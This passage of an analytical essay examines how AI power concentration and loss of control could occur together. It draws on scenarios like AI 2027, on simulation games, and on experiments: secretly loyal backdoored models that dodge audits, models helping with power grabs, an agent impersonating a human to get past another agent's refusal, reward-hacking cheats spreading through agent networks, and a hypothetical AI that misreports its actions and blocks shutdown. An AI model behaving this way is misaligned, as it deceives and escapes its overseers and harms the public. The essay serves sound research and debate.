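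This caution uses up OpenBrain's lead over China. To regain it, the president invokes the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, and closes the five next-largest American AI projects. OpenBrain buys most of their compute, which raises its share of the world's compute from 20 to 50 percent. An enlarged committee of five to ten technology executives and five to ten officials, including the president, now commands the AI.

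Some of these people fantasise about taking over the world, perhaps by giving the AI a secret loyalty. They hold back partly because their allies or the AI might betray them. The AI's readable reasoning would also expose a secret loyalty, just as it exposes misalignment. Every member can see records of what the others ask the AI, so nobody can easily use it to plot against the rest.

By March 2028, the committee could probably decide the presidential election, because its AI would be the best campaign adviser in the world. The committee gives both major parties equal access, partly on principle and partly because someone might tell the public if it didn't. The opposition candidate wants Congress to control the AI, but loses. Over the next few years, almost everyone becomes comfortable, while a tiny circle controls the AI. Many countries join a world government that the United States obviously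 dominates.

In this ending, the Americans face loss of control first and power concentration second, as in Katzke and Futerman's account. Avoiding loss of control helps cause the concentration of power, because the delay prompts the government to merge the country's AI projects.

The Chinese government, meanwhile, loses control of its own AI. DeepCent's model is misaligned and secretly offers to betray China in a deal with the American AI, in return for a share of the resources in space. Around 2030 the two systems help bring down the Chinese government in a bloodless coup. Power concentration and loss of control therefore happen at the same time in different countries, and China's loss of control adds to American power, because American dominance depends partly on the betrayal.

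Rodriguez and Cox summarise the two endings of AI 2027 as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. The second description is debatable, since Americans still vote in that ending. Its accuracy depends largely on whether a newly elected president could overrule the committee or open it to other people, which AI 2027 leaves fairly vague.

### Later revisions and AI 2040

In a note added in November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues explained that 2027 had been their most likely single year for AI that matches people at most tasks, but that their median estimates were somewhat later. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, each only one month behind. In the original story, OpenBrain had a lead of about two months and used it up by slowing down. With a one-month lead, the same slowdown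 would probably put it in third place, so its managers would find it harder to justify.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a recommendation rather than a forecast. At first, companies race towards superintelligence and are on course to reach it in 2030. The American and Chinese governments then agree to a slowdown that each can verify, and the world spends about a decade working on alignment before superintelligence arrives in 2040.

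Buteau, in *AI 2040 is a governance plan not a forecast*, says AI 2040 aims to avoid two results of the same race: loss of human control, and a temporary monopoly over superintelligence by a few executives, officials or states. In the plan, research becomes transparent and many companies and countries catch up with the leaders, so compute and control of AI are spread more widely than in either ending of AI 2027. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan also presents slower AI development as a way to give governments more time to make policy.

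The authors clearly see the two risks as parts of one problem. But they chose the outcome in advance, so the scenario is no evidence that a real slowdown would spread power. In *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Boaz Barak is pleasantly surprised by how much the plan does to distribute power, but he warns that very intrusive inspections could concentrate it and that a pause might protect the leading labs from newcomers.

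### Apex AI

In the 80,000 Hours story about Apex AI, the AI obeys its makers throughout. In 2029 Apex builds AI that matches human scientists at AI research, and competitors follow within months. The government then merges the country's AI projects under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets only three of the nine seats, so on paper the other members could outvote it, but it also supplies the security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

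By 2032 the council directs hundreds of millions of AI workers, and AI companies pay most federal taxes. Apex wants to merge with its competitor Paradox AI, which would give the combined company 60 percent of the compute for American AI. The president objects, but the council's economic models predict disaster if anyone blocks the merger. Citizens who ask their AI advisers, usually made by one of the two companies, hear that the merger is in the national interest.

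By 2035, Apex and Paradox executives control what the other council members know. Their systems both draft and evaluate most proposals. The executives could seize power openly but don't need to.

The story assumes that the executives can make AI loyal to them and keep it loyal through years of rapid progress. If they can't, the same events lead to a joint scenario. All of the council's AI systems share Apex's architecture, so a hidden fault could affect them all. If Apex's AI had acquired its own aims, and these happened to favour the merger, everyone outside the company, and perhaps everyone inside it, would have seen the same events in 2032.

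### Behind closed doors

Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from Apollo Research, consider what could happen if developers make their best AI available only within their own organisations. They call this *internal deployment*. In both of their scenarios, a company starts by using AI to do the work of its AI researchers, who are its scarcest and most valuable employees. This helps the company that is already ahead get further ahead, so it has a reason to stop selling its best models and use them for research instead. It then holds most of the advantage in AI, while governments still hold political power but can't see what the company is doing.

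In the first scenario, the company unknowingly uses AI that is *scheming*, meaning it secretly and strategically pursues goals its developers didn't intend. The AI may replace the researchers who are supposed to check its safety. As it takes over more of the work, it gains access to more compute and other resources, and the company controls it less and less.

In the second scenario, the company keeps control. An intelligence explosion inside its data centres gives it economic and other power that nobody outside notices or limits, and democratic institutions break down, gradually or abruptly.

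Stix and colleagues treat these as separate threats, but both could follow from the same opening. Executives could secretly gain power over a country while a scheming AI secretly gained power over them. As in a coup plot, the secrecy that protected the executives would also protect the AI. Barak makes the related point that AI failures can go unnoticed in closed deployments because millions of ordinary users aren't there to spot them.

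| Scenario | Who holds most compute | Who holds political power | Who controls the AI at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, race | OpenBrain, with DeepCent second | The president and a small committee, then nobody | Nobody |
| AI 2027, slowdown | OpenBrain, with half the world's total | An American committee and elected leaders | The committee in America, nobody in China |
| AI 2040 | Many companies in several countries | Governments bound by a verified agreement | People, if the plan works |
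| Apex AI | Apex and Paradox | Formally the council, in practice the executives | The executives |
| Closed doors, loss of control | One secretive company | Existing governments at first | Nobody |
| Closed doors, hidden power | One secretive company | Increasingly the company | The company |

### Simulation games

In a simulation game, players with competing aims can surprise the designer because they make the choices that, in a written scenario, the author makes for every character. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 games of Intelligence Rising played between September 2020 and July 2024.

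A typical game had 8 to 12 players in four teams. Two teams played governments, usually the United States and China, and two played technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represented two years. The teams divided their research effort among different kinds of AI and chose two other actions, which could be anything from a treaty to a cyberattack. They could keep their choices secret. A facilitator then decided what happened, using dice and scores for each team's military, cyber and diplomatic power. Near the end, teams could deploy "radically transformative AI", which would change society about as much as farming or the steam engine did, and a die roll decided whether it was safe.

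Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't count how many games ended in power concentration, loss of control or both. Facilitators filled in a report form after only 17 of the 43 games, and three facilitators later pooled their recollections, so most of the results are approximate.

| Event | How often it happened |
|---|---|
| Someone stole AI models or research secrets | Very commonly |
| Several teams deployed the most advanced AI on the final turn | Often |
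| Governments competed directly, which often required nationalising companies | In a large minority of games |
| The side that was behind attacked to stop the leader | In quite a few games |
| Rivals agreed to slow down or develop the AI together | In a few games, and somebody commonly cheated |
| Decisive cyber power ended the game early | Infrequently |
| A team delayed its final deployment because of imminent safety concerns | Never |

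The last result is striking because many of the players knew about AI safety, and facilitators offered the deploying team the option to delay in almost every game. Some groups paused before anyone reached the most advanced AI, and those games tended to go better. Players seem to have found it easier to stop when the most advanced AI was still some way off. The late launches may be partly due to the game format, since a player who launches dangerous AI in the last few minutes gets an exciting finish and doesn't have to live with the result.

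The games are weaker evidence about power concentration. Gruetzemacher and colleagues summarise the usual ending as "winners take all rather than winner takes all", because more than one team often succeeded. This spread power between rival blocs but increased the danger, since one unsafe system was enough to make the outcome bad for everyone. If each system had an independent 80 percent chance of being safe, three systems would all be safe only 51 percent of the time (0.8³).

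In the American bloc, the company often kept the final say over deployment even after partnering with the government. Yet players frequently resisted the idea that one company could grow rich enough to dominate the future. Gruetzemacher and colleagues wonder whether this resistance was good judgement or a failure of imagination, and mention the power of the East India Company in the 1700s.

The game's design also determines much of what one would want to learn from it. Only a few teams can build advanced AI, so development is concentrated from the start, and dice determine how often AI is unsafe. The facilitators helped design the game, judged the players' actions and wrote the paper. The players' choices are the most informative part. Players stole, cheated and attacked when they were behind, and kept going when they were ahead.

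### One joint scenario, two ways to fail

The following example combines these elements in an imaginary country. The first three steps are the same in both versions.

1. **A spending race.** Five developers compete until the cost of training a leading model drives three of them out. The two survivors own 70 percent of the country's AI compute. The larger one, Developer A, serves most banks, hospitals and ministries. Its managers control its AI, and parliament can still break it up. Regulators could stop the process here by preventing Developer A from buying its former competitors' data centres.

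2. **A rival's advance.** A foreign developer announces AI that can design weapons better than any human team. The cabinet declares an emergency and puts four ministers and Developer A's chief executive in charge of a national AI programme. These five people now direct most of the compute, and the courts can't see their secret decisions. The two governments could still agree to pause, or parliament could set a date on which the emergency powers end.

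3. **A rushed deployment.** Developer A's safety team asks for twelve weeks to test its next model and gets two. The tests reveal some odd behaviour but nothing conclusive. An independent inspector with the authority to delay the launch could stop it, but the five have no wish to appoint one.

In the first version, the model is a misaligned superintelligence. It replaces tax inspectors, army planners and most of Developer A's engineers, and for a year it does everything the five people ask. They postpone the election, and when judges object, nobody is left to enforce their ruling. Meanwhile, the model trains its own successor and takes over security at the data centres. The last good chance to stop it comes just before this, while engineers can still cut its power and restore the old model.

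Later, the five order the successor to end a weapons programme. It reports that it has done so, but the factories keep running. A minister tries to shut down the data centres, but the locks no longer open for the technicians. The five, who had taken power from the citizens, have now lost it to the AI. The officials and engineers who might have helped them are gone.

In the second version, the model is ordinary AI with no long-term goals. Developer A installs it as security software for its customers and for itself. One night it mistakes a routine change of digital keys for a break-in and locks out every human user. Banks can't make payments and hospitals can't open patient records. Developer A's engineers know exactly what is wrong but can't send out a correction, because the software has locked them out too.

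A correlated failure like this can do enormous damage even if each system is quite reliable. Suppose that 1,000 organisations each have a 1 percent chance of a serious AI failure in a given year. On average, ten fail each year, whether they use separate systems or the same one. If their systems are separate and fail independently, the chance that 30 or more fail in the same year is less than one in a million. If they all depend on one system that fails as a whole, there is a 1 percent chance each year that all 1,000 fail together.

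Developer A could have prevented most of the damage by testing the software on a few customers first. The customers could have kept a second supplier or a way to override the software by hand. Even without these precautions, technicians can visit each site and restore the systems within weeks, so the loss of control is severe but temporary.

The five people decide which regions get their banks and hospitals back first, and ask parliament to extend their emergency powers until the danger has passed. If parliament refuses, the country has suffered a terrible accident in a concentrated market, but no lasting concentration of power. If it agrees and never gets the powers back, a failure of ordinary software will have helped a small group gain lasting control of the country.

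The second version requires far fewer assumptions about AI, since the AI doesn't have to deceive or outwit anyone. But people get another chance after the failure, which they don't in the first version.

### Barak's "hot mess"

Both versions have a clear sequence of causes, but Barak thinks a real disaster would probably be less orderly. Besides power concentration and loss of control, he lists three other kinds of bad outcome. One is catastrophic misuse, such as devastating cyberattacks or biological attacks. Another is a geopolitical shift that gives authoritarian countries great power over democracies. The third is the "hot mess", in which many problems combine and no single event or cause explains the result.

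Barak guesses that if AI turns out badly, it will be through a hot mess. He compares it to the First World War, which no country intended to become a four-year global conflict.

In his example, people blame AI for widespread job losses, and public anger slows the construction of data centres. Compute becomes scarce, so companies reserve it for their most profitable customers. Terrorists then use AI in a serious attack, and the American government panics and stops the public release of new models. The best AI is now used only for secret research and national security. News leaks that some of these systems have acted in the outside world without permission. China begins a secret programme of its own, and both countries race out of fear, until one thinks it has a temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first.

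Power concentration and loss of control both contribute to the risk of war, although neither has to reach its extreme form and either might have been manageable alone. The restrictions leave advanced AI in few hands without creating a dictator, and the misaligned systems cause alarm without taking over. Counting only complete takeovers would therefore miss how milder forms of the two risks can make each other more dangerous.

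The story's sequence of events could also be interrupted at many points. For example, more data centres might relieve the shortage, or the government might restrict only the most dangerous uses of AI. But fixing one problem would leave others that could combine in a different way.

Barak also compares AI 2027 with a story from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In that story, an AI called Sable escapes and creates a virus so that people desperate for a cure will give it compute, and no human group has to gain power over the others first. Barak finds AI 2027 much more realistic because it depends less on a sudden leap in ability and more on a series of systems inside believable institutions. He still considers the AI 2027 scenario less likely than he once did, given how current models behave, and expects there would be warning signs.

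### What a detailed story can establish

Each added detail can make a story easier to believe, but it also gives the story another way to be wrong. A rushed deployment after a foreign breakthrough is more likely than one that also involves a leak to the press and a six-to-four vote. Gruetzemacher and colleagues accordingly describe scenarios as "plausible but not necessarily likely".

A joint scenario can be much more likely than any single story about how it happens. If there were 40 mutually exclusive routes to it, each with a probability of 0.5 percent, the chance that one of them would happen would be 20 percent. Showing that the vote in AI 2027 would never take place would rule out only one route. But nobody has a complete list of routes, and a long list may reflect the author's imagination rather than the real probability.

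AI 2027 has two endings, but this doesn't mean each has a 50 percent chance. Kokotajlo and colleagues finished the race ending first, then wrote the slowdown ending because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome from similar premises. They think it very plausible that nobody would have caught Agent-4 at all, in which case there would have been no vote.

Accurate earlier predictions give AI 2027 some credibility. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its authors, published a scenario in 2021 that correctly anticipated American limits on chip exports and training runs costing 100 million dollars. Scott Alexander, who helped write AI 2027, credits it in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) with predicting the rapid spread of AI coding agents in early 2026. But these successes mostly concern technology and policy over a few years, and are much weaker evidence about whether a president would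 accept a treaty or an AI would betray its makers. Kokotajlo and colleagues also say their uncertainty grows substantially after 2026.

The stories are most useful against the claim that power concentration and loss of control can never happen together. If the slowdown ending is possible, that claim is false. The stories can't test the weaker claim that each risk makes the other less likely. That would require knowing how often each risk occurs without the other and how often they occur together, and a set of stories that writers chose to tell can't provide those frequencies.

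## What experiments on AI models show

Researchers can use experiments to measure how often single steps of a joint scenario happen, but not how often a coup would end with the plotters losing control of their AI. They can test whether someone can hide a loyalty in a model, whether models help people who want power over others, and whether one system's bad behaviour spreads to the systems around it.

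### Hiding a loyalty in a model

In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained "sleeper agents", models that behave normally until a particular input triggers a harmful behaviour. Ordinary safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that someone who plants a backdoor like this chooses the trigger and the behaviour in advance, while someone who plants a secret loyalty chooses only a goal, such as advancing one person's interests, and the model works out what to do in each situation.

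Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built the first models with a limited version of such a loyalty. They retrained three sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the largest about 20 times as big as the smallest. In certain conversations, the models encouraged the user to take extreme and harmful action that favoured one politician, but otherwise they behaved like ordinary assistants.

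At every size, the loyalty appeared in about 70 percent of the 200 test conversations that should have triggered it. It appeared in no more than 1 in 40 conversations where the circumstances were wrong, and in no more than 1 in 100 where a different politician stood to gain.

Lamerton and Roger then audited the models, giving auditors different amounts of information about what to look for. When auditors didn't know whom the models were loyal to, five standard techniques, each tried 30 times on every model, never revealed the loyalty. Once they knew the politician's name, direct questions revealed it in 10 to 17 percent of attempts. An automated auditor given full information drew out the behaviour in 40 to 50 percent of its conversations with the retrained models, but it also got loyal-looking answers in 70 percent of its conversations with the smallest untouched model.

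Checking the training data worked better. An AI monitor that read samples of the data detected harmful conversations even when they made up only 3 percent of it, although it raised more false alarms as the share fell. A customer who sees only the finished model would therefore find this kind of loyalty hard to detect, while someone who can see how the developer made the model would find it easier. That access helps little if the plotter is the developer's head of research, who may also control the records.

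Auditors can also examine a model's internal activity. In 2025, four human teams investigated a model that secretly exploited flaws in the scoring system used to train it. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later released a copy for other researchers (*Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, 2025). According to Lamerton and Roger, methods that look inside a model can recover hidden objectives like this one, while asking the model never worked under realistic conditions. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) gives auditors 56 more models to practise on, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some are secretly loyal to a country, and none admits its behaviour when asked.

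The 70 percent figure matters to plotters as well as auditors. A company trying to influence millions of conversations would lose little if the loyalty failed in three out of ten. But if a coup depended on five acts of loyalty, each with an independent 70 percent chance, all five would happen only 17 percent of the time (0.7⁵).

A plotter might also fail to align an AI with their own interests because it learns the wrong loyalty. When Lamerton and Roger trained one model in a cruder way, it also favoured other politicians in 19 percent of the conversations designed to test this, mostly ones whose politics were similar to the intended politician's. It seems to have learned loyalty to a political camp rather than to a person. This is a small example, and the models were weak by 2026 standards and were never given any power.

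A model can also favour someone without anyone having planned it. The LessWrong post *a research agenda for secret loyalties* describes a case from July 2025, when users found that Grok 4 looked up Elon Musk's stated views before answering some sensitive political questions. Musk owns xAI, which makes Grok. The company called the behaviour unintended and said it arose because the model could identify xAI as its maker. People noticed this case quickly because Grok's searches were visible.

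### Asking models for help with a power grab

A would-be ruler may not need a secretly loyal AI model if ordinary models will help anyone who asks. *The Dictatorship Eval* (Andy Hall, March 2026) tested whether they would, using 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarians. In some, the user wants to build a mass surveillance system, hide an AI model's safety problems from inspectors, or search customers' data for a company's critics.

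Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4 complied with half and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 percent. When Hall instead asked for small changes to software that obviously had an authoritarian purpose, all five models complied nearly every time. GPT-5.4 repaired a database of citizens' "social credit" scores. Opus 4.6 added record-keeping to a system that gave worse answers to a company's critics, but it refused to improve a program for identifying dissidents.

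A human programmer might recognise such a project and resign or call a journalist. Hall's results suggest that AI programmers in early 2026 mostly wouldn't, even though their developers' published rules required them to. However, AI judges scored the answers, and Hall had not yet compared their scores with human raters' scores.

Newer models do better. Live in the Future's *The Alignment Tax* reports that in a later run with 20 models, Claude Fable 5 refused 91 percent of the requests, while Llama 4 Maverick refused none. But according to Hall's newsletter, Free Systems, Anthropic now uses the test in training as well as evaluation, so some of the improvement in Claude's scores may reflect practice on this kind of question. Hall therefore wants to add new scenarios and keep them secret.

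In *PowerBench*, Martorell, Brau and colleagues (2026) looked at less blatant requests. They sent 768 short messages to 24 models, 12 from American developers and 12 from Chinese ones. Every message about power asked for help without mentioning a method, so a model couldn't object to the means.

| What the user wants | Average refusal rate |
|---|---|
| To gain power that nobody else loses | 3.1% |
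| To make someone else lose power | 14.5% |
| To take power from someone else | 23.6% |
| To take power from an individual | 13.8% |
| To take power from a whole society | 41.3% |
| Something sensitive that shifts no power, such as dark fiction | 20.3% |

All 24 models refused power grabs more often than the other two kinds of request about power, and refusals were most common when a whole society would lose out. Even then, the models helped more than half the time. This is weaker evidence of danger than Hall's, because some of the requests involve ordinary ambitions, such as winning a promotion that would displace a superior. Martorell and colleagues ran the experiment with the models' step-by-step reasoning switched off. In a preliminary test of eight models, switching it on led to fewer refusals.

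The odds that a model would refuse to help with a power grab roughly doubled when the user claimed to be an AI agent. This might slow an AI takeover a little, but Martorell and colleagues point out that it also gives AI agents a reason to pose as humans.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes an agent that tried to get around another agent's refusal. A copy of Fable 5.1 asked a helper agent to post comments on some code. The helper refused because the instruction hadn't come from a person, so Fable 5.1 started a new helper and told it that the human user was speaking. Another safeguard blocked the command. Anthropic found workarounds of this general kind in fewer than 0.01 percent of the internal exchanges it monitored, and says they were attempts to finish the user's task rather than pursue a separate goal. The case still shows that an AI's refusal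 is a weak check if another AI can replace the one that refused.

AI models can also help foreign governments run influence operations. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) tested 17 models with material from more than 2,100 real influence operations by authoritarian states. Most of the models assisted at least some of the time, and some invented details that made the original claims more harmful.

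### When refusals help the people in power

Not every refusal protects against power concentration. Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026), in *Blind Refusal*, found that models routinely refuse to help people get around rules, even when the rules are deeply unjust or come from an illegitimate authority. They add in a Philosophy of Computing piece, also titled *Blind Refusal* (2026), that a follow-up study found the same deference to rules when users wanted to evade measures like those in Hall's scenarios. A model might therefore help an official build a surveillance system and then refuse to help a citizen avoid it.

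For *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026), the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions at Meta, asked models to write flyers and poems that criticised governments. The models refused 14 percent of requests about permissive countries and 34 percent of requests about repressive ones, where people have the most reason to criticise their government.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, looked for a political pattern in the refusals of ten models. Chinese models were much more likely to refuse a request about China than an identical one about a foreign or imaginary country. They also reacted more to attempts to organise people than to criticism, and often refused to help with peaceful pro-government rallies. This matches research showing that Chinese censorship concentrates on posts that could bring crowds together. But Liu and colleagues can't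 tell whether regulation causes the pattern, because Chinese and American models also differ in training data and design.

A model that refused every political request would do very well on Hall's test but be useless to an opposition party. A model needs to distinguish a power grab from resistance to one, and someone has to decide where the line is. If the developer decides, its model might refuse an elected government's lawful request. Hall mentions the objection that private companies would then be dictating to the public's representatives, in which case a safeguard against a powerful government would increase the developer's power.

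When a model refuses an official's order, the official sees a model they can't control, but its developer may have trained it to refuse and be satisfied with the result. Chin and colleagues argue that whether a model is under control depends on who is supposed to control it.

### How cheating spreads between agents

Hall and PowerBench tested models one at a time, but a government or bank that ran on AI would use thousands of agents that read one another's work. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) studied what happens when one such agent breaks a rule. Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models.

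Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests was faulty, so every correct solution failed. The agent could honestly accept the failure or report the faulty test, or it could cheat by writing a program that produced the wrong answer the test required, which the instructions explicitly forbade. In most experiments, the agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' programs, which usually showed whether the system had accepted or rejected each one.

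The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna, the model Vaid used most. The results come from several experiments, so small differences between rows mean little.

| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Nothing, because it worked alone | 7% |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat that the system had accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat that an audit had later reversed | 68% |
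| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a teammate's warning | 82% |
| A cheat with no label and a teammate's warning | 20% |

Vaid suggests two reasons for this. An accepted cheat seems to signal to the other agents that cheating is allowed, and many mentioned the acceptance in their written reasoning. The cheat also shows them a method that works, which would explain why some agents copied cheats that the system had rejected.

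The AI reviewer's results partly support Barak's hope that AI systems can watch one another. The reviewer ran on the same model as the agents it checked, yet it approved only 1 of 172 cheats and showed no sign of collusion. But catching a cheat did not always stop it from spreading, since 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record copied it anyway.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the unlabelled programs of six neighbours. Vaid set one agent in each network to cheat in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 percent cheated, compared with 2 percent of the others. When honest agents stayed silent, the overall share of agents that cheated grew from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later, but it reached only 12 percent when they posted warnings.

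When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, after seeing a cheat accepted, 70 percent of agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 percent of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, most of that difference disappeared, which suggests that the habit depends mainly on what the agent has just read.

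Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but Google DeepMind researchers saw one appear by itself when they gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures to prove. The technology site tbreak reported in September 2026 that one agent found a flaw in the proof-checking program, and that fake solutions to the remaining problems spread through a shared library in 27 minutes. Other agents examined the fakes, complained and refused to take part, but Vaid notes that they had no means of stopping the spread. Something similar happened outside research on cheating in July 2026, when, according to Redwood Research, about 1,200 OpenAI agents used an unauthorised message board and about 700 of them attacked another company.

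### Relying on a few suppliers

Vaid's results make correlated failures more plausible, because agents that almost never cheat alone may nearly all cheat after seeing the same example. Anderson warns in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that a group of agents can be unsafe even if each is safe by itself, and that copies of one model might fail together. Developers may not find such problems in time. Anthropic admits that its automated behaviour tests had "relatively thin coverage of multi-agent scenarios".

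But models differ a great deal. When the record contained one accepted cheat, 96 percent of GPT-5.6 Luna agents cheated, compared with 58 percent of GPT-5.6 Terra agents. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of its cases, although a model with a true cheating rate of 3 percent could also produce 84 clean cases.

Having fewer suppliers again leaves the average harm unchanged but makes it possible for almost all organisations to fail at once. Suppose 100 organisations each choose between a model that copies an accepted cheat 96 percent of the time and one that never does. If half choose each model and all of them see the same cheat, about 48 will copy it. If they all choose the same model, and either choice is equally likely, the average is still 48, but the actual number will be either about 96 or 0.

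A single supplier can also correct a fault for every customer at once, if it notices the fault and its correction works. Buying from several suppliers may not stop a fault from spreading if their agents read the same records. Two open models, made by Meta and Alibaba, also cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. The most direct test of whether relying on few suppliers makes things worse would be to compare a network of identical agents with one that mixes several companies' models, but Vaid did not do this.

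The cheating agents did not lock anyone out or try to gain power, and people could have shut them down at any time. The experiments therefore concern an early step towards loss of control. They might also bear on power concentration. If agents treat other kinds of approved wrongdoing the same way, a ruler might need only one illegal order to be accepted before the rest of an automated civil service followed the example. Vaid tested only programming problems, so this remains a guess.

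### Laboratory tests and real politics

These experiments don't cover the people most able to seize power with AI. Hall tested the public versions of models, but the chief executive of an AI company could have engineers retrain a model that refused. Hall expects that such an executive, or a powerful official, could always get around a model's safeguards. High refusal rates are therefore better evidence of what models would do for ordinary users than of what they would do for presidents and chief executives.

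Much of a real struggle for power also depends on how soldiers, judges and rivals react. A researcher can describe their situation in a prompt, but nobody in the experiment faces a real risk of prison. Some models may also notice that the situation is artificial and behave differently than they would in a real crisis. Anthropic found signs inside Mythos 5.1 that it sometimes recognised a test without saying so.

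Multiplying these results together also wouldn't give the probability of a joint scenario. The 70 percent from Lamerton and Roger and the 94 percent from Vaid come from different models doing unrelated tasks, and one step could make the next more or less likely. For example, a secretly loyal agent might spread its behaviour through a network, or its strange conduct might alert honest agents. Lamerton and Roger also tested their models only in short conversations, which can't show whether a loyalty would survive years of retraining.

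## What companies and governments have done

By late 2026 the leading AI companies were enormously valuable, but none had a large lead over the others. Critics accused Anthropic and OpenAI of putting speed before safety, and OpenAI's agents had probed government websites without the company's knowledge. Milder forms of both power concentration and loss of control had therefore appeared outside the laboratory, sometimes at the same company.

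### Revenue, capital and compute

A company's revenue is a rough measure of how much people and businesses depend on its AI, though it doesn't separate the two. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd calculated that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's about tenfold.

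Such different growth rates can concentrate a market very quickly. Suppose two companies start with equal revenue, and one grows tenfold a year while the other grows 3.5-fold. After one year, the faster company's share of their combined revenue is:

10 / (10 + 3.5) = 0.74

After two years it is 89 percent. But no company can grow tenfold for long, and Todd leaves open whether Anthropic can keep growing this fast once it earns most of the industry's revenue. He also thinks competition from open models tends to hold prices below what the AI is worth to customers. Still, revenue pays for compute, which helps a company build better models and win more customers.

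Investors can supply money for compute too. According to the commentator James Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, Anthropic was seeking a valuation above $2 trillion as it prepared to sell shares to the public. A high valuation allows a company to raise a lot of cash by selling a small part of itself.

Compute is unevenly spread between countries. Europe is one of the richest regions in the world, but a plan proposed in November 2026 by the European Union's envoy for industrial AI would raise its share of the world's computing capacity to only 15 percent by 2030, EUbusiness reported.

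AI developers also have more access to their models than their customers do. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes Peter Wildeford's very rough guess that AI companies can run their own models with 10,000 times as much compute as members of the public can. A company that sells AI to everyone may therefore still get far more out of it than any customer does.

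### No developer is far ahead

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index of how capable models are. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported these scores in October:

| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 169 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 169 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OpenAI | 168 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 166 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | 166 |

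Google trails the leaders by only three points. It gained nine points in about a month, up from the 157 that Gemini 3.8 Flash scored in early September. On a separate index, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) puts the new model level with GPT-6 Astra at 53 points, 23 more than Google's last model above its cheaper Flash range. Google had fallen well behind, and it caught up with a single release.

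Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are not far behind either. The best of them at cybersecurity in October was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored 160 on Epoch's cybersecurity index, compared with 171 for the leaders, and roughly matched the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. Open models make it harder for one company to cut everyone else off from AI, but they also make loss of control harder to reverse, because a developer can't recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

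In practice, the gap between open and closed models may be wider than this. Epoch gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and planning research, with one attempt at each and no human help. No model met Epoch's standards reliably, but the best closed models did well on clearly defined tasks such as coding and data analysis. Open models struggled even with those. A business that lost access to the leading companies' AI could not switch to an open model and carry on as before.

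Public rankings also leave out unreleased models. Mowshowitz points out that the recent acceleration in AI progress is much clearer once Anthropic's unreleased models are included. One company could therefore have a bigger lead than anyone outside it knows. But a company would need a very large lead to defeat an army or ignore a court, and no public evidence suggests that any company has one.

### Signs of haste

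In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause even if its rivals did not. In Gan's simulated race, one developer slowing down alone reduces the risk much less than a rule for everyone, which suggests an argument for Anthropic's decision. But every competitor can use the same argument, and if they all do, nobody slows down.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since asked the whole industry to slow down. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that he named the growing role of AI in building its successors as his first concern. He proposed releasing the most advanced models more slowly without completely stopping research, according to *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news story based on the *Financial Times*. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, thought the idea worth considering.

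Many people found Anthropic's position unconvincing. On November 18 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, organised a statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its main complaint, The Next Web reported, was that Anthropic warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. By their count, more than 1,000 people signed within a week, ranging from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster.

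The statement shows how widely people distrust Anthropic, but the number of signatures doesn't establish whether the company is reckless. A developer might behave as the statement describes because it sincerely fears a more careless rival, or because it is using safety as an excuse to get ahead. Görgen notes that about 80 of the 261 pages in Anthropic's share prospectus concern risk factors, including catastrophic or existential risks to humanity. But companies have legal reasons to list every danger they can think of, so a long list is weak evidence of caution.

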